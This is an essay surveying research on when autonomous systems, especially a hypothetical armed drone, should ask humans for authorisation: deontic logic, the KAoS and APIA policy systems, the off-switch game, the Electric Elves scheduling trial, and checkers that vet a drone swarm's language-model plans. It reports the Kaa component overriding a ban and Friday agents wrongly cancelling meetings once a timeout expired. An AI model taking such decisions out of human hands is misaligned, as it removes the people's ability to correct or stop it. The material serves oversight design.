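Georg Henrik von Wright, the philosopher whose 1951 work started the modern subject, however, leaves open in *The Analysis of Norms* whether "may" and "must not" define each other, and he gives permission its own symbol. A *strong permission* in his sense is one that somebody has explicitly given. He also lists six parts of any command, permission or prohibition: its character (must, may or must not), its content, the condition under which it applies, the authority who gives it, the subject who receives it, and the occasion. For the launchers, the authority is the commander and the occasion is any time before noon. Nobody can fill in these parts for the lorry because nobody made a rule about it, so if the attack on it goes wrong, investigators won't find anyone who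 permitted it.

Unfortunately, "strong" has a second meaning, an ambiguity that *Obligation free choice and the logic of weakest permissions* points out. In this other sense, an action is strongly permitted if every way of doing it is permitted. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, sets out the formulas. Let d mean that the agent meets all the rules, and let ◇ and □ mean "possibly" and "necessarily":

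- Weak permission: Pφ = ◇(d ∧ φ). It is possible to do φ and meet all the rules.
- Strong permission: Pˢφ = □(φ → d). Anyone who does φ necessarily meets all the rules.

If a commander strongly permits attacks on launchers in this second sense, the drone may attack a launcher beside a tent full of refugees, because that is still an attack on a launcher. A weak permission means only that some attack on a launcher would be within the rules, without specifying which. Commanders usually mean that the drone may attack launchers, with the obvious exceptions, and neither kind of permission quite expresses this.

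Mixing weak permission with the everyday kind causes a worse problem. Under weak permission, Pφ implies P(φ ∨ ψ), so if the drone may hold fire, it may "hold fire or bomb the village". This sounds odd but is harmless on its own. In ordinary speech, though, someone who may have an apple or a banana may choose either, so P(φ ∨ ψ) implies both Pφ and Pψ. Software that used both principles could derive permission to bomb the village from permission to hold fire, and could derive permission for any other act in the same way.

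Shi distinguishes two kinds of permission for cases where the outcome also depends on somebody else. A city lets a factory dump any amount of a pollutant into a river as long as the fish survive. More than 100 grams a day in total kills them, and a second factory upstream might be dumping up to 60. If the permission covers only amounts that *ensure* the fish survive, the factory can dump up to 40 grams. If it covers amounts that *admit of* their survival, the factory can dump up to 100, because the fish would survive if the other factory dumped nothing. An order to attack a house "as long as no civilian dies" is ambiguous in the same way when the house might not be empty. Shi proves that neither kind of permission can be defined in terms of the other in such settings, so a language with only one of them can't express both meanings of the order.

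### KAoS

KAoS is a policy system from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2006), in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*, describe how they used it on real robots. An operator writes policies outside the robot's own program, and they come in four kinds:

- A positive authorisation permits an action ("drones may attack launchers in the valley").
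- A negative authorisation forbids one ("drones may not attack within 200 metres of a house").
- A positive obligation requires an action ("robots must give a warning before they move").
- A negative obligation waives such a requirement.

Each robot has a component called a guard, which intercepts the actions the robot attempts and checks them against the policies in about ten milliseconds. But the guard checks only actions that a current policy covers and lets all others through, so an action nobody thought of goes ahead, as it would under weak permission.

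That is a reasonable choice for a robot that has to beep before it moves. For a weapon, someone would have to start with a general ban on firing and add exceptions. KAoS allows this because its policies can have priorities. Van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies* that when two policies conflict, the one with the higher priority wins. With a low-priority ban on all attacks and a higher-priority permission to attack launchers, the drone would not attack the fuel lorry. A theorem prover also looks for conflicts in advance and alerts an administrator to those it can't resolve.

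When a policy blocks a robot's action, the failure can trigger new obligations. In a simulated Mars mission for NASA, an astronaut told a robot to take his picture, but a policy forbade it to move into range. The robot then had to notify the astronaut and, after checking with him that this was acceptable, try to pass the job to a second robot. In a project for the US Office of Naval Research, one person supervised four robots that were looking for a clear lane for a landing. Networking software could move the robots to restore lost communications, but Johnson and colleagues wrote a policy that required the supervisor's approval first. A robot that has lost its own link can't request approval, so this works only while some route to the supervisor remains.

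KAoS can also lift a ban without asking anyone. *Kaa* (Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues, 2005) presents a component of the same name that adjusts how much autonomy a machine has. Kaa works within limits that people set, and its designers intended it to weigh options using decision theory, which combines the probability of each outcome with its value. In a transport security project, a policy kept robots out of a restricted area. Kaa detected a fire there and authorised a one-time override so that robots that could help were allowed in. This is sensible when the worst likely result is a robot in the wrong place. In a weapon, the same component would let software decide that an emergency justifies breaking a rule. Arkin's design requires two people to make that decision.

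### APIA

KAoS gives every unmentioned action the same treatment. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, let the person in charge choose. APIA stands for "Architecture for Policy-Aware Intentional Agents", and its software looks for a plan that reaches a goal while following a policy. A plan is *strongly compliant* if the policy is known to permit every step and *non-compliant* if it is known to forbid any of them. Otherwise the plan is *weakly compliant*, which is where the attack on the fuel lorry belongs. The agent's behaviour mode sets which plans it will accept:

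| Mode | Steps that the policy neither permits nor forbids | Forbidden steps |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | Never | Never |
| Cautious | Only if no fully permitted plan works | Never |
| Subordinate | Freely | Never |
| Best effort | Only if no fully permitted plan works | Only if no other plan works |
| Subordinate when possible | Freely | Only if no other plan works |
| Utilitarian | Freely | Freely |

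A paranoid drone would leave the lorry alone and a subordinate one could attack it. A cautious drone would attack it only if that was necessary for its goal, such as stopping the launchers from moving. The names are a little unfair, since the paranoid setting seems right for a weapon.

When two plans are both weakly compliant, the modes that prefer better compliance choose the one with fewer unpermitted steps. Firing a missile without permission counts the same as turning without permission, so the agent would choose a plan with one unpermitted missile launch over a plan with two unpermitted turns. APIA also treats every past action as compliant, so that an agent that once had to break a rule can go back to following the rules. This helps with planning, but investigators would need a separate record of what the agent had done.

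If firm rules in Meyer and Inclezan's APIA both oblige and forbid the same action at the same moment, the program has no solution. In Arkin's governor, by contrast, the prohibition takes precedence. APIA's rules can also begin with "normally", in which case a firm duty to refrain counts as an exception. For example, a commander could write that attacks on launchers are normally permitted, and add a firm duty to refrain if there are tents nearby.

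None of the modes includes asking a person, because Meyer and Inclezan left communication to future work. A mode for asking would be easy to describe. The agent would do what the policy permits, avoid what it forbids, and send a request about anything else. The drone would then ask about the lorry. The demonstrations so far are very simple, with an agent called Alice who walks through an office to greet a colleague.

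The falling aircraft creates a problem for the strict modes. If the policy permits neither the village nor the outpost as a crash site, a paranoid agent finds no acceptable plan and the aircraft crashes anyway. Shi's logic avoids this because its definition requires every agent to have at least one permitted action in every state. Whoever writes the aircraft's rules has to make sure they meet this requirement.

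### How an answer creates permission

A request for authorisation is a speech act, something people do by communicating, like promising or giving an order. Von Wright counts commands, permissions and prohibitions as norms, but he considers requests only related to norms. Asking for authorisation does not in itself change what the drone is permitted to do.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a logic that makes this precise. The doctrine of double effect sometimes allows harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. Their *deontic cognitive event calculus* builds on the event calculus, a logic that tracks which facts start and stop being true as events happen. It adds operators for what agents believe, say, intend and ought to do, including these:

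- B(a, t, φ): agent a believes φ at time t.
- S(s, h, t, φ): agent s tells agent h that φ.
- I(a, t, φ): agent a intends φ.
- O(a, t, φ, χ): in situation φ, agent a ought to bring about χ.

The rule for communication lets one infer B(h, t, B(s, t, φ)) from S(s, h, t, φ). If the drone tells the operator that the truck is a launcher, the operator believes that the drone believes it, but need not agree. Likewise, if the operator replies that the drone may fire, it follows only that the drone believes the operator believes this. Under a second rule, an agent intends to carry out a duty if it believes it is in a certain situation and correctly believes that it has that duty there. Neither rule explains why a "yes" from the operator permits the attack when a "yes" from a passer-by wouldn't.

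The calculus doesn't require express permission either. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first condition for an acceptable action is that the agent can't prove that it is forbidden. An attack on the fuel lorry would pass this test but would still have to meet the other conditions, such as having good effects that sufficiently outweigh the harm.

A logic of authorisation also needs *institutional power*, which the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot analysed in 1996. An institution's rules let certain people create new facts by performing certain acts, as when a registrar marries a couple. Jones and Sergot wrote A ⇒ₛ B for "in institution s, A counts as B". For the drone, the rule might be that the operator pressing "yes" counts as authorisation of the attack. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, separate counting as something from causing it, and tie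 power to a person's role. A cleaner who leans on the key causes the same signal to reach the drone, but this doesn't count as authorisation because the cleaner doesn't have the operator's role.

Power also differs from permission, and Artikis and Sergot specify the two separately, along with obligation, for systems whose members might break the rules. Suppose a commander orders the operator not to approve any attack near a house until a lawyer has reviewed it, and the operator approves one anyway. If the operator still has the power to approve, the attack is authorised, though the operator has disobeyed an order. If the commander has made the power depend on the lawyer's review, the approval is void and the drone does not fire, so only this second version protects the people in the house. Similarly, a rule could forbid the operator with relatives at the outpost to choose the crash site,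 or it could remove that operator's power to choose it.

KAoS also uses "counts as" rules. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, an agent meets an obligation if the required action, or any plan that counts as that action, has been performed before the deadline. In their Mars scenario, after an astronaut's spacesuit fails, bringing him to the habitat and nursing him counts as ensuring his safety. These rules need careful checking, because a badly written one could make the answer to a factual question, such as whether a house is empty, count as approval of an attack.

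With power included, the event calculus can express what happens when the operator answers. Sending request r makes only one new fact true, that r is pending. For a "yes" from person o at time t, the rule could be:

grant(o, r) initiates permitted(action(r)) at t if pending(r) and power(o, r) hold at t, and t is before deadline(r)

If any of these conditions fails, the "yes" is just a message.

### The drone's request in full

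The drone's request about the truck might look like this, with invented figures. The time is 11.41, and the commander's advance authorisation for launchers runs until noon.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Fire one missile at the truck at the marked position |
| Reason | The truck appears to be a launcher, but it is 80 metres from a house, and attacks within 200 metres of a house need approval |
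| Alternatives | Keep circling in case the truck drives away from the house, or leave and search elsewhere |
| Expected harm | Up to three deaths in the truck; if the house is occupied, probably two to four people killed or injured there |
| Uncertainty | 85 per cent confidence that the truck is a launcher; nobody seen at the house in 12 minutes, but no view inside |
| Who may answer | The operator on duty, to whom the commander has delegated attacks near houses, or the commander |
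| Deadline | 11.50, when the drone must leave to have enough fuel to return |
| Default action | Hold fire and return to base |

The reason is the easiest field in the request to get wrong. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord observe that if people learn a system's intentions only by asking it, they depend on its honesty. The drone should therefore take the reason from the constraint that triggered the request and from the planner's records, rather than compose an explanation afterwards.

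Their calculus also cannot handle uncertainty, though they were working on a probabilistic version. It can express that the drone believes the truck is a launcher, but not that the drone is 85 per cent sure. It also assumes that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which they admit is not true of normal people. An operator who reads "80 metres from a house" may not work out that a family could die, so the request has to state the expected harm explicitly.

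The request is in one of five states at any time:

- *Pending:* the drone has asked, and nobody with the power to answer has done so. It may not fire.
- *Granted:* someone with that power has agreed in time. The drone may fire at this truck, under the conditions stated.
- *Denied:* someone with that power has refused. The drone holds fire and may continue with the alternatives.
- *Expired:* the deadline has passed without a valid answer, and the drone carries out the default action.
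- *Withdrawn:* the drone has cancelled the request, for example because the truck drove more than 200 metres from any house and the advance authorisation now covers it.

A request can leave the pending state only once, so a late "yes" at 11.51 changes nothing, and the drone would have to send a new request before it could fire. Without this rule, a delayed message could authorise an attack on a scene that nobody had looked at for several minutes. A grant must also expire, perhaps one minute after the answer or as soon as anyone appears outside the house. The grant would only be an input to something like Arkin's permission-to-fire variable, so an operator could still stop the weapon after granting the request.

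For the falling aircraft, "denied" is an incomplete answer, because refusing the village amounts to choosing the outpost. The message should make the operator choose between two named places instead of "yes" and "no".

### What a question implies

The wording of a question can do harm even if the machine would never carry out the action. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, give the example of someone who tells a robot to punch "the student" when two students are present. Many robots ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before any moral reasoning. Such a robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. If the answer is Alice, it refuses because punching her is forbidden. By then it has implied that it might punch one of them, and its refusal doesn't rule out punching Bob. People expect questions to be relevant,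 and it only makes sense to ask which student is meant if the robot might punch at least one of them. In earlier experiments, people who had observed such exchanges thought the robot more willing to break the rule and judged the forbidden action more acceptable.

Jackson and Williams changed the order of the steps. Their software makes a temporary copy of the robot's model of the world and simulates each possible meaning of the command in that copy. It then sorts the meanings into those the robot could permissibly carry out and those it couldn't, with reasons. If several are acceptable, the robot asks only about those. If only one is acceptable, the robot says it is assuming that meaning and acts on it. If none are, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.

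They tested the last case with 80 people recruited online, who each watched one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office asks a robot to steal the cash box. In one video the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one, and in the other it says it can't steal either one because stealing is forbidden. Viewers of the refusal rated the theft as less permissible. The Bayes factor was 18.7, meaning that the data were about 19 times as likely if the predicted difference existed as if it didn't. The evidence was far stronger for an effect on what viewers thought the *robot* considered permissible, with a Bayes factor of about 12,900. Viewers also found the refusal more appropriate than the question, and the robot that refused more intelligent.

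This is good evidence that the refusal worked better than the question in that scene. It is weaker evidence that questions corrupt people, because the refusal also reminded viewers that stealing is forbidden, and the experiment had no version in which the robot neither refused nor asked. The participants also watched a scripted scene about petty theft and made no decisions themselves, so their situation was very different from that of an operator deciding whether to release a missile.

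The rule that a robot should assume the only acceptable meaning of an ambiguous command would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose an operator says "hit the truck" when there are two trucks, one of them beside a hospital. The software would rule out the truck beside the hospital, assume the operator meant the other one and attack it. But the operator may have meant the truck beside the hospital and not noticed the hospital. Jackson and Williams accept that a robot should ask for confirmation where a wrong assumption could have very serious consequences.

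Their remedy also needs some adjustment for requests for authorisation, since a drone that offers to fire if the operator agrees is openly willing to fire. The drone can still avoid asking for something that nobody has the power to permit. The commander can allow an attack within 200 metres of a house, but no one can lawfully allow an attack on soldiers who have surrendered. The software should therefore record who, if anyone, can lift each prohibition, and check this before it sends a request. It should also check any alternatives it lists, because the operator may assume that a listed attack is lawful.

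## When should a machine ask?

A drone that asks about everything its orders leave open will soon send more requests than one operator can read properly. Each request takes up the operator's time, the target may escape during the wait, and the answer may be wrong. Designers therefore need a way to decide when a request is worth sending.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a very simple version of this choice. A robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a person. U may be positive or negative. The person knows it, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the person, and it has three options:

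- It can act immediately, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then lets it act, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The third option is a request for authorisation. A person who knows U and chooses sensibly will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. The same must then hold for the averages:

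E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Asking is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. So the robot has no reason to disable its off switch, which is what the game was meant to investigate.

The proof assumes that the person makes no mistakes, that asking has no drawbacks, and that the person knows at least as much as the robot. U also has to measure the right thing, because the operator with relatives at the outpost might choose perfectly by their own U and still harm the village.

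Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. This person allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic choices. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the robot's best alternative is:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

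Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the person reverses what the robot would have done. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's answers track U. The second is the loss the reversals would cause if they happened at random. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of its driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

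### Putting numbers on a request

Suppose a strike on the truck has a 0.8 probability of destroying a launcher, valued at +10, and a 0.2 probability of killing a family, valued at −100. These figures are invented. In a real system someone would have to choose them, and deciding how many launchers a family is worth is a moral judgement that can't be calculated.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
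| Fire without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 |
| Hold fire | 0 |
| Ask a perfect judge | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Now suppose the operator wrongly approves a share *a* of the bad strikes and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the good ones, and that each request costs *c*. The value of asking is then:

V = 8(1 − r) − 20a − c

With a penalty of 1 for each request and both error rates at 10 per cent, asking is worth 4.2, still much better than holding fire. If the operator never rejects a good strike, *V* = 7 − 20*a*, which reaches zero at *a* = 0.35. Above that rate, the drone does better to hold fire than to ask. If the operator approves everything, *V* falls to −13, which is worse than having no operator, because the drone makes the same strikes and also incurs the penalty for asking. Given automation bias, designers can't assume that *a* will stay below 0.35.

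Wrongful approvals also do more damage than wrongful refusals. An extra percentage point of wrongful approvals adds 0.2 to the damage, compared with 0.08 for wrongful refusals, so with these figures an operator in doubt should usually refuse.

Whether a request is worthwhile also depends on the software's confidence. If it puts the probability of a good strike at p, firing without asking has an expected value of 110p − 100, which is positive once p exceeds about 0.91. Above that level, the software would fire if it could not ask, so consulting a perfect judge raises the expected value by 100(1 − p). If each request reduces the payoff by 1, a drone that followed this calculation would stop asking once it was 99 per cent sure, even if its operator were infallible.

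That would be reasonable only if the software were right 99 per cent of the time when it reported 99 per cent confidence. If it were right only 80 per cent of the time, firing without asking would have an average value of −12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. A drone can use the calculation to choose between asking and holding fire, but should never use it to skip a request that the commander requires, such as the one for attacks within 200 metres of a house.

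### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person has all the relevant knowledge. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) divide it between the person and the machine. In their example, someone wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two versions its code works properly on. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

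| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to answer without knowing which code it has. Their best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code causes a minor failure at worst. This policy is worth 1.75. Always asking can therefore be a mistake even when the person is perfectly rational.

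However, if the assistant could say which code it had, the person would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can be left to decide. This is a good argument for including the picture, the uncertainty and the reason in a drone's request. Partial improvements are less reliable. In some cases, they found that adding a limited channel for messages, or giving the person more information, made it optimal for the machine to ask *less* often.

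A request for approval can fail completely if it comes without an explanation. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) imagines a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors detect that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the stack will probably fall into the aisle. The operator can't see this, and knows only that 30 per cent of such lifts are hazardous, with an average value of −840, and that the rest are worth +430. The average lift is therefore worth +49, so she would approve if asked. Asking would reduce the value by 100 without changing the outcome, so the robot goes ahead with the lift without asking.

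If both sides understand a request as a warning, the operator stops the lift and the team loses 100 instead of 840. But a request works as a warning only if the robot doesn't also send one before every safe lift. In Tong's model, the operator can learn over repeated rounds, partly from the outcomes she sees. In practice, those outcomes may be fallen stacks in a warehouse, or deaths if the system controls a weapon.

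The model is rather artificial because the robot can only proceed or ask, whereas a real robot could also report the broken bracket or refuse to make the lift. The example still gives good reason to be wary of screens that show the same "Proceed?" for every action.

### Whom to ask, and how long to wait

In the examples so far, the person has always answered. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes what happened when people didn't answer Electric Elves, software that the researchers tried on their own group at the University of Southern California. The software gave each person an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch.

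The first version learned from its user's past choices when to ask. If the user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. One copy of Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

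Scerri and colleagues replaced the single time limit with *transfer-of-control strategies*, which set out in advance whom to ask, how long to wait and what to do next. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A strategy can also include D, an action that gains time, such as postponing a meeting. Under HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, and eventually makes the decision itself if the human still hasn't replied.

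The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decisions are, how soon they are likely to answer, what waiting costs, and what it costs to buy time. For a strategy that gives the human until time T and then returns the decision to the agent, the expected value is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + [Q_A − W(T)] ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until t. The first term covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the agent's own decision if none does.

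The agent should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. If that loss doesn't accelerate and an answer is always equally likely in the next minute, the agent should keep waiting indefinitely. Gaining extra time is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because it doesn't help if the user would have answered promptly anyway or is absent.

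The drone above the truck had nine minutes, from 11.41 to 11.50. Suppose the operator takes five minutes to answer on average and, until they answer, is equally likely to do so in any given minute. The chance of an answer in time is then about 83 per cent. If a perfect answer is worth 8, the request is worth about 6.7 before subtracting the drawbacks of asking. Electric Elves users took about an hour on average to answer when Friday contacted them on a handheld device. At that speed, the chance falls to 14 per cent and the value to 1.1, which leaves only 0.1 if the drawbacks count for 1.

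When Friday takes a decision back, it can choose any of the options, whereas the armed drone can only fall back on its default of holding fire. The drone could ask the operator until 11.45 and the commander until 11.50, and then fly home. It could also call a second drone to watch the truck and so gain time.

The improved Fridays chose their strategies with a Markov decision process, a standard method of planning under uncertainty. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays itself. It never repeated the first version's serious mistakes, and most of its remaining errors were requests made a few minutes too early.

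Users were less happy about Friday posting their location on the web and storing their credit card numbers. Some started arriving at meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Some also wanted firm rules on top of the calculation, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or require Friday to ask them in certain situations. A commander will surely want the same guarantees for a missile, which can do far more harm than a badly scheduled meeting.

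The trial is unusually good evidence because it lasted months and involved real decisions. But the developers were among the users, and nobody's life depended on the result. The trial also took place long before current AI, although the problem of people not answering messages remains.

In a further test of the planner, as the researchers raised the penalty for rescheduling, Friday's plans at first included more requests and then fewer. When the penalty was low, mistakes did little harm, and when it was very high, the right decision was obviously to leave the meeting alone. High stakes alone are thus a poor reason to ask, because they sometimes make the right decision obvious. A drone doesn't need to ask about an attack that would be unacceptable even if the truck were certainly a launcher.

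### A search-and-rescue swarm

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes drones that search for missing people and check their permissions before making a decision. One drone might be allowed to start tracking a possible victim immediately, while another needs a person to confirm the sighting first. Operators can change these permissions during a mission, for instance if the weather is unlike anything the vision software was trained on.

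The same research group at the University of Notre Dame later built CAIRN, which uses a language model to interpret clues such as a dropped hat. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) explains when CAIRN lets a drone follow a clue without approval. A statistical model assigns probabilities to five search strategies, such as searching trails or waterways. If one strategy clearly leads, say with 65 per cent, a drone may follow or switch to it without asking, but needs the operator's approval to switch to any other. If four strategies have between 21 and 23 per cent each and the fifth has 12, the drone may switch among the first four as long as it notifies the operator, but must ask before trying the fifth.

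The swarm therefore asks *less* when its model is less certain which strategy is best, whereas in the off-switch game uncertainty is the reason to ask. CAIRN's rule makes sense if the leading strategies are about equally good, because choosing the wrong one then makes little difference. But the probabilities may also be close because the model lacks a crucial fact. The drone wouldn't ask an operator who has just heard from the family that the girl loves water, even though that operator could identify the best strategy.

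In CAIRN, a drone may make a two-minute detour to look at a red object in a tree, but it queues a longer detour for people or the swarm's planning software to consider. Fixed limits on altitude, range and battery reserve apply whatever the language model recommends. Three language-model "advocates", for safety, ethics and regulation, review plans, and CAIRN refers a plan to the operator if they can't agree on it.

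*Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) gives examples of recommendations from an earlier version of these advocates. In one, a drone with five minutes of battery left was making a forced landing on a neighbour's lawn. The safety advocate recommended speeding up the delivery or landing safely, while the regulatory advocate recommended strict separation from the restricted property. This advice was of little use to an operator who had to land on that property.

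Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation, with seven types of missing person, 20 clues and three locations. In the mission they describe in detail, seven drones search for a girl in the Rocky Mountains. They find a doll, which supports continuing to search the area where she was last seen, and later a red hat by a lake. The hat makes a search of the water much more likely to succeed, but not by enough for the swarm to switch without approval. The swarm alerts the operator, who approves the switch, and a drone finds the girl on the shore.

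Cleland-Huang and colleagues report that the system behaved as expected, but they give no success rate or comparison with an ordinary grid search. They set many of its probabilities by their own judgement. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages would take several minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a lost hat, but not for an aircraft about to crash. They planned to have the system running on physical drones by autumn 2025.

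In a follow-up, *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2025) added a separate program that checks the language model's search plans. The program estimates how likely the missing person is to be in each area, given the terrain and the time since anyone last saw them. It then accepts a plan, sends it to the operator or rejects it, depending on the proposed area's rank and how its probability compares with that of the best area.

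The language model judged the relevance of clues correctly in 57 of 60 cases, but the clues it missed included smoke from a campfire. When clues lay near the expected search area, the checker approved 53 per cent of the resulting plans, sent 43 per cent to the operator and rejected 5 per cent. The figures for more distant clues were 26, 30 and 44 per cent. The checker responded to distance, but these shares don't show whether it sent the right plans to the operator. An operator who had to review 43 per cent of the plans would still be busy.

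Approvals rose when the checker took account of the new clue before judging the plan. This is sensible, since a hat found by the lake makes it more likely that the girl is there. However, the checker uses the clue only if the language model has judged it relevant. If the model mistakes a stranger's hat for the girl's, the checker also becomes more likely to approve the plan, so the check is less independent of the model than it looks.

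### Learning when to ask

Designers wrote most of CAIRN's rules by hand, but a machine can also learn when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models such a machine. At each step, the machine chooses to act or ask, and the human chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can correct an action only if the machine has asked. Both get the same score, which drops a lot if something unsafe happens and slightly whenever the machine asks or the human oversees.

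Overman and Bayati tested this in a simulated grid. After the machine had learned an efficient route to a goal, they put lava across the route in three places. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated human knew where the lava was but not where the goal was, and corrected the machine by choosing a safe step at random. During training, violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and interventions from about half of the steps to 28.2 per cent.

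It is encouraging that such clumsy help was enough. But the human in this test never mistook lava for safe ground, which corresponds to a = 0 in the formula for the strike. The machine also learned by making unsafe moves, which is acceptable only in simulation. Overman and Bayati ran a second test with software tools instead of a grid, but they used a language model in the human's role, so neither test shows how real operators would respond.

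A larger field called *learning to defer* trains programs to pass some cases to an expert. The usual rule is to hand over a case when the expert is more likely to be right than the program. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that this can waste information. In its example, the program has one feature of a case and the expert has another, and both are needed to identify the category. Either one deciding alone will sometimes be wrong, so the program should learn when to request the expert's feedback and combine it with its own information. Other papers, including *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), deal with experts who change or are overloaded.

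Combining the human's and the machine's knowledge is the better method for reading an X-ray, but it is risky for authorisation. If the software treats the operator's "no" as one more piece of evidence, a high enough estimate that the truck is a launcher could outweigh it, and the drone would fire. The drone can use what the operator tells it to improve that estimate, but a refusal has to stop the attack however high the estimate is.

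## How should a failing aircraft choose where to crash?

An operator can stop a missile by refusing approval, but a falling aircraft will crash whatever the operator decides, so the designers of the damaged drone have to give it a default crash site and a deadline after which it goes there.

Suppose the drone is 300 metres up and sinking at 5 metres a second, so it has 60 seconds left. It can reach the village in 15 seconds and the outpost, in the opposite direction, in 35. If it circles while it waits, the operator has to answer within 60 − 35 = 25 seconds, because after that the drone can reach only the village. In general, the time for an answer is:

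D = h/v − t − m

Here h is the height, v the sink rate, t the flying time to the farther site, and m a safety margin, which the example sets at zero. The result is sensitive to the sink rate. If the drone is really sinking at 6 metres a second, it has 50 seconds left and the operator has only 15 of those to decide. The software should therefore calculate the deadline from the worst plausible sink rate.

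The drone's path while it waits also affects how long the operator has to decide. If it heads straight for the village, it moves away from the outpost as it loses height, and the operator has only 12.5 seconds. If it flies towards the outpost for 10 seconds and then circles, both sites are 25 seconds away and the operator has 35 seconds. These figures ignore wind and the extra height an aircraft loses in a turn, but a drone that keeps both sites in reach still gives the operator more time than one that heads for its default site immediately.

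Even 35 seconds is a short time, since one operator in Mercier and colleagues' experiment took that long just to understand that a ground robot was returning to base.

Engineers can write the deadline as a formal requirement. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe temporal logics, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", and a subscript can set a time limit. For the circling drone, the requirement could be:

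□(request → ◇₍₀,₂₅₎ committed)

The drone must commit to a site within 25 seconds of sending any request, whether or not anyone has answered. Without this limit, a drone would comply even if it chose the outpost in its last second of flight.

### ETHAN

The drone also needs a way to choose its default. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, present ETHAN, a language for programming the software agent that flies a civilian drone. In normal flight, the agent follows plans that people have already checked against the rules of the air. It makes an ethical comparison only if it has no suitable plan or the plans it has tried aren't working:

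1. The agent sends its goal to a separate planner, along with a list of ethical concerns, such as "do not collide with people".
2. The planner returns possible plans and labels each one with the concerns it might violate.
3. The agent looks up the rank of each concern in its policy. A higher number means a worse violation.
4. The agent compares the plans from the highest rank down. At the first rank where they differ, it prefers the plan with fewer violations.

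In one scenario, which the researchers developed with a former Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, a drone is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner offers three options:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with people | People (5); low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4); objects on the ground (3); low-flying rule (2); the drone itself (1) |
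| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4); low-flying rule (2) |

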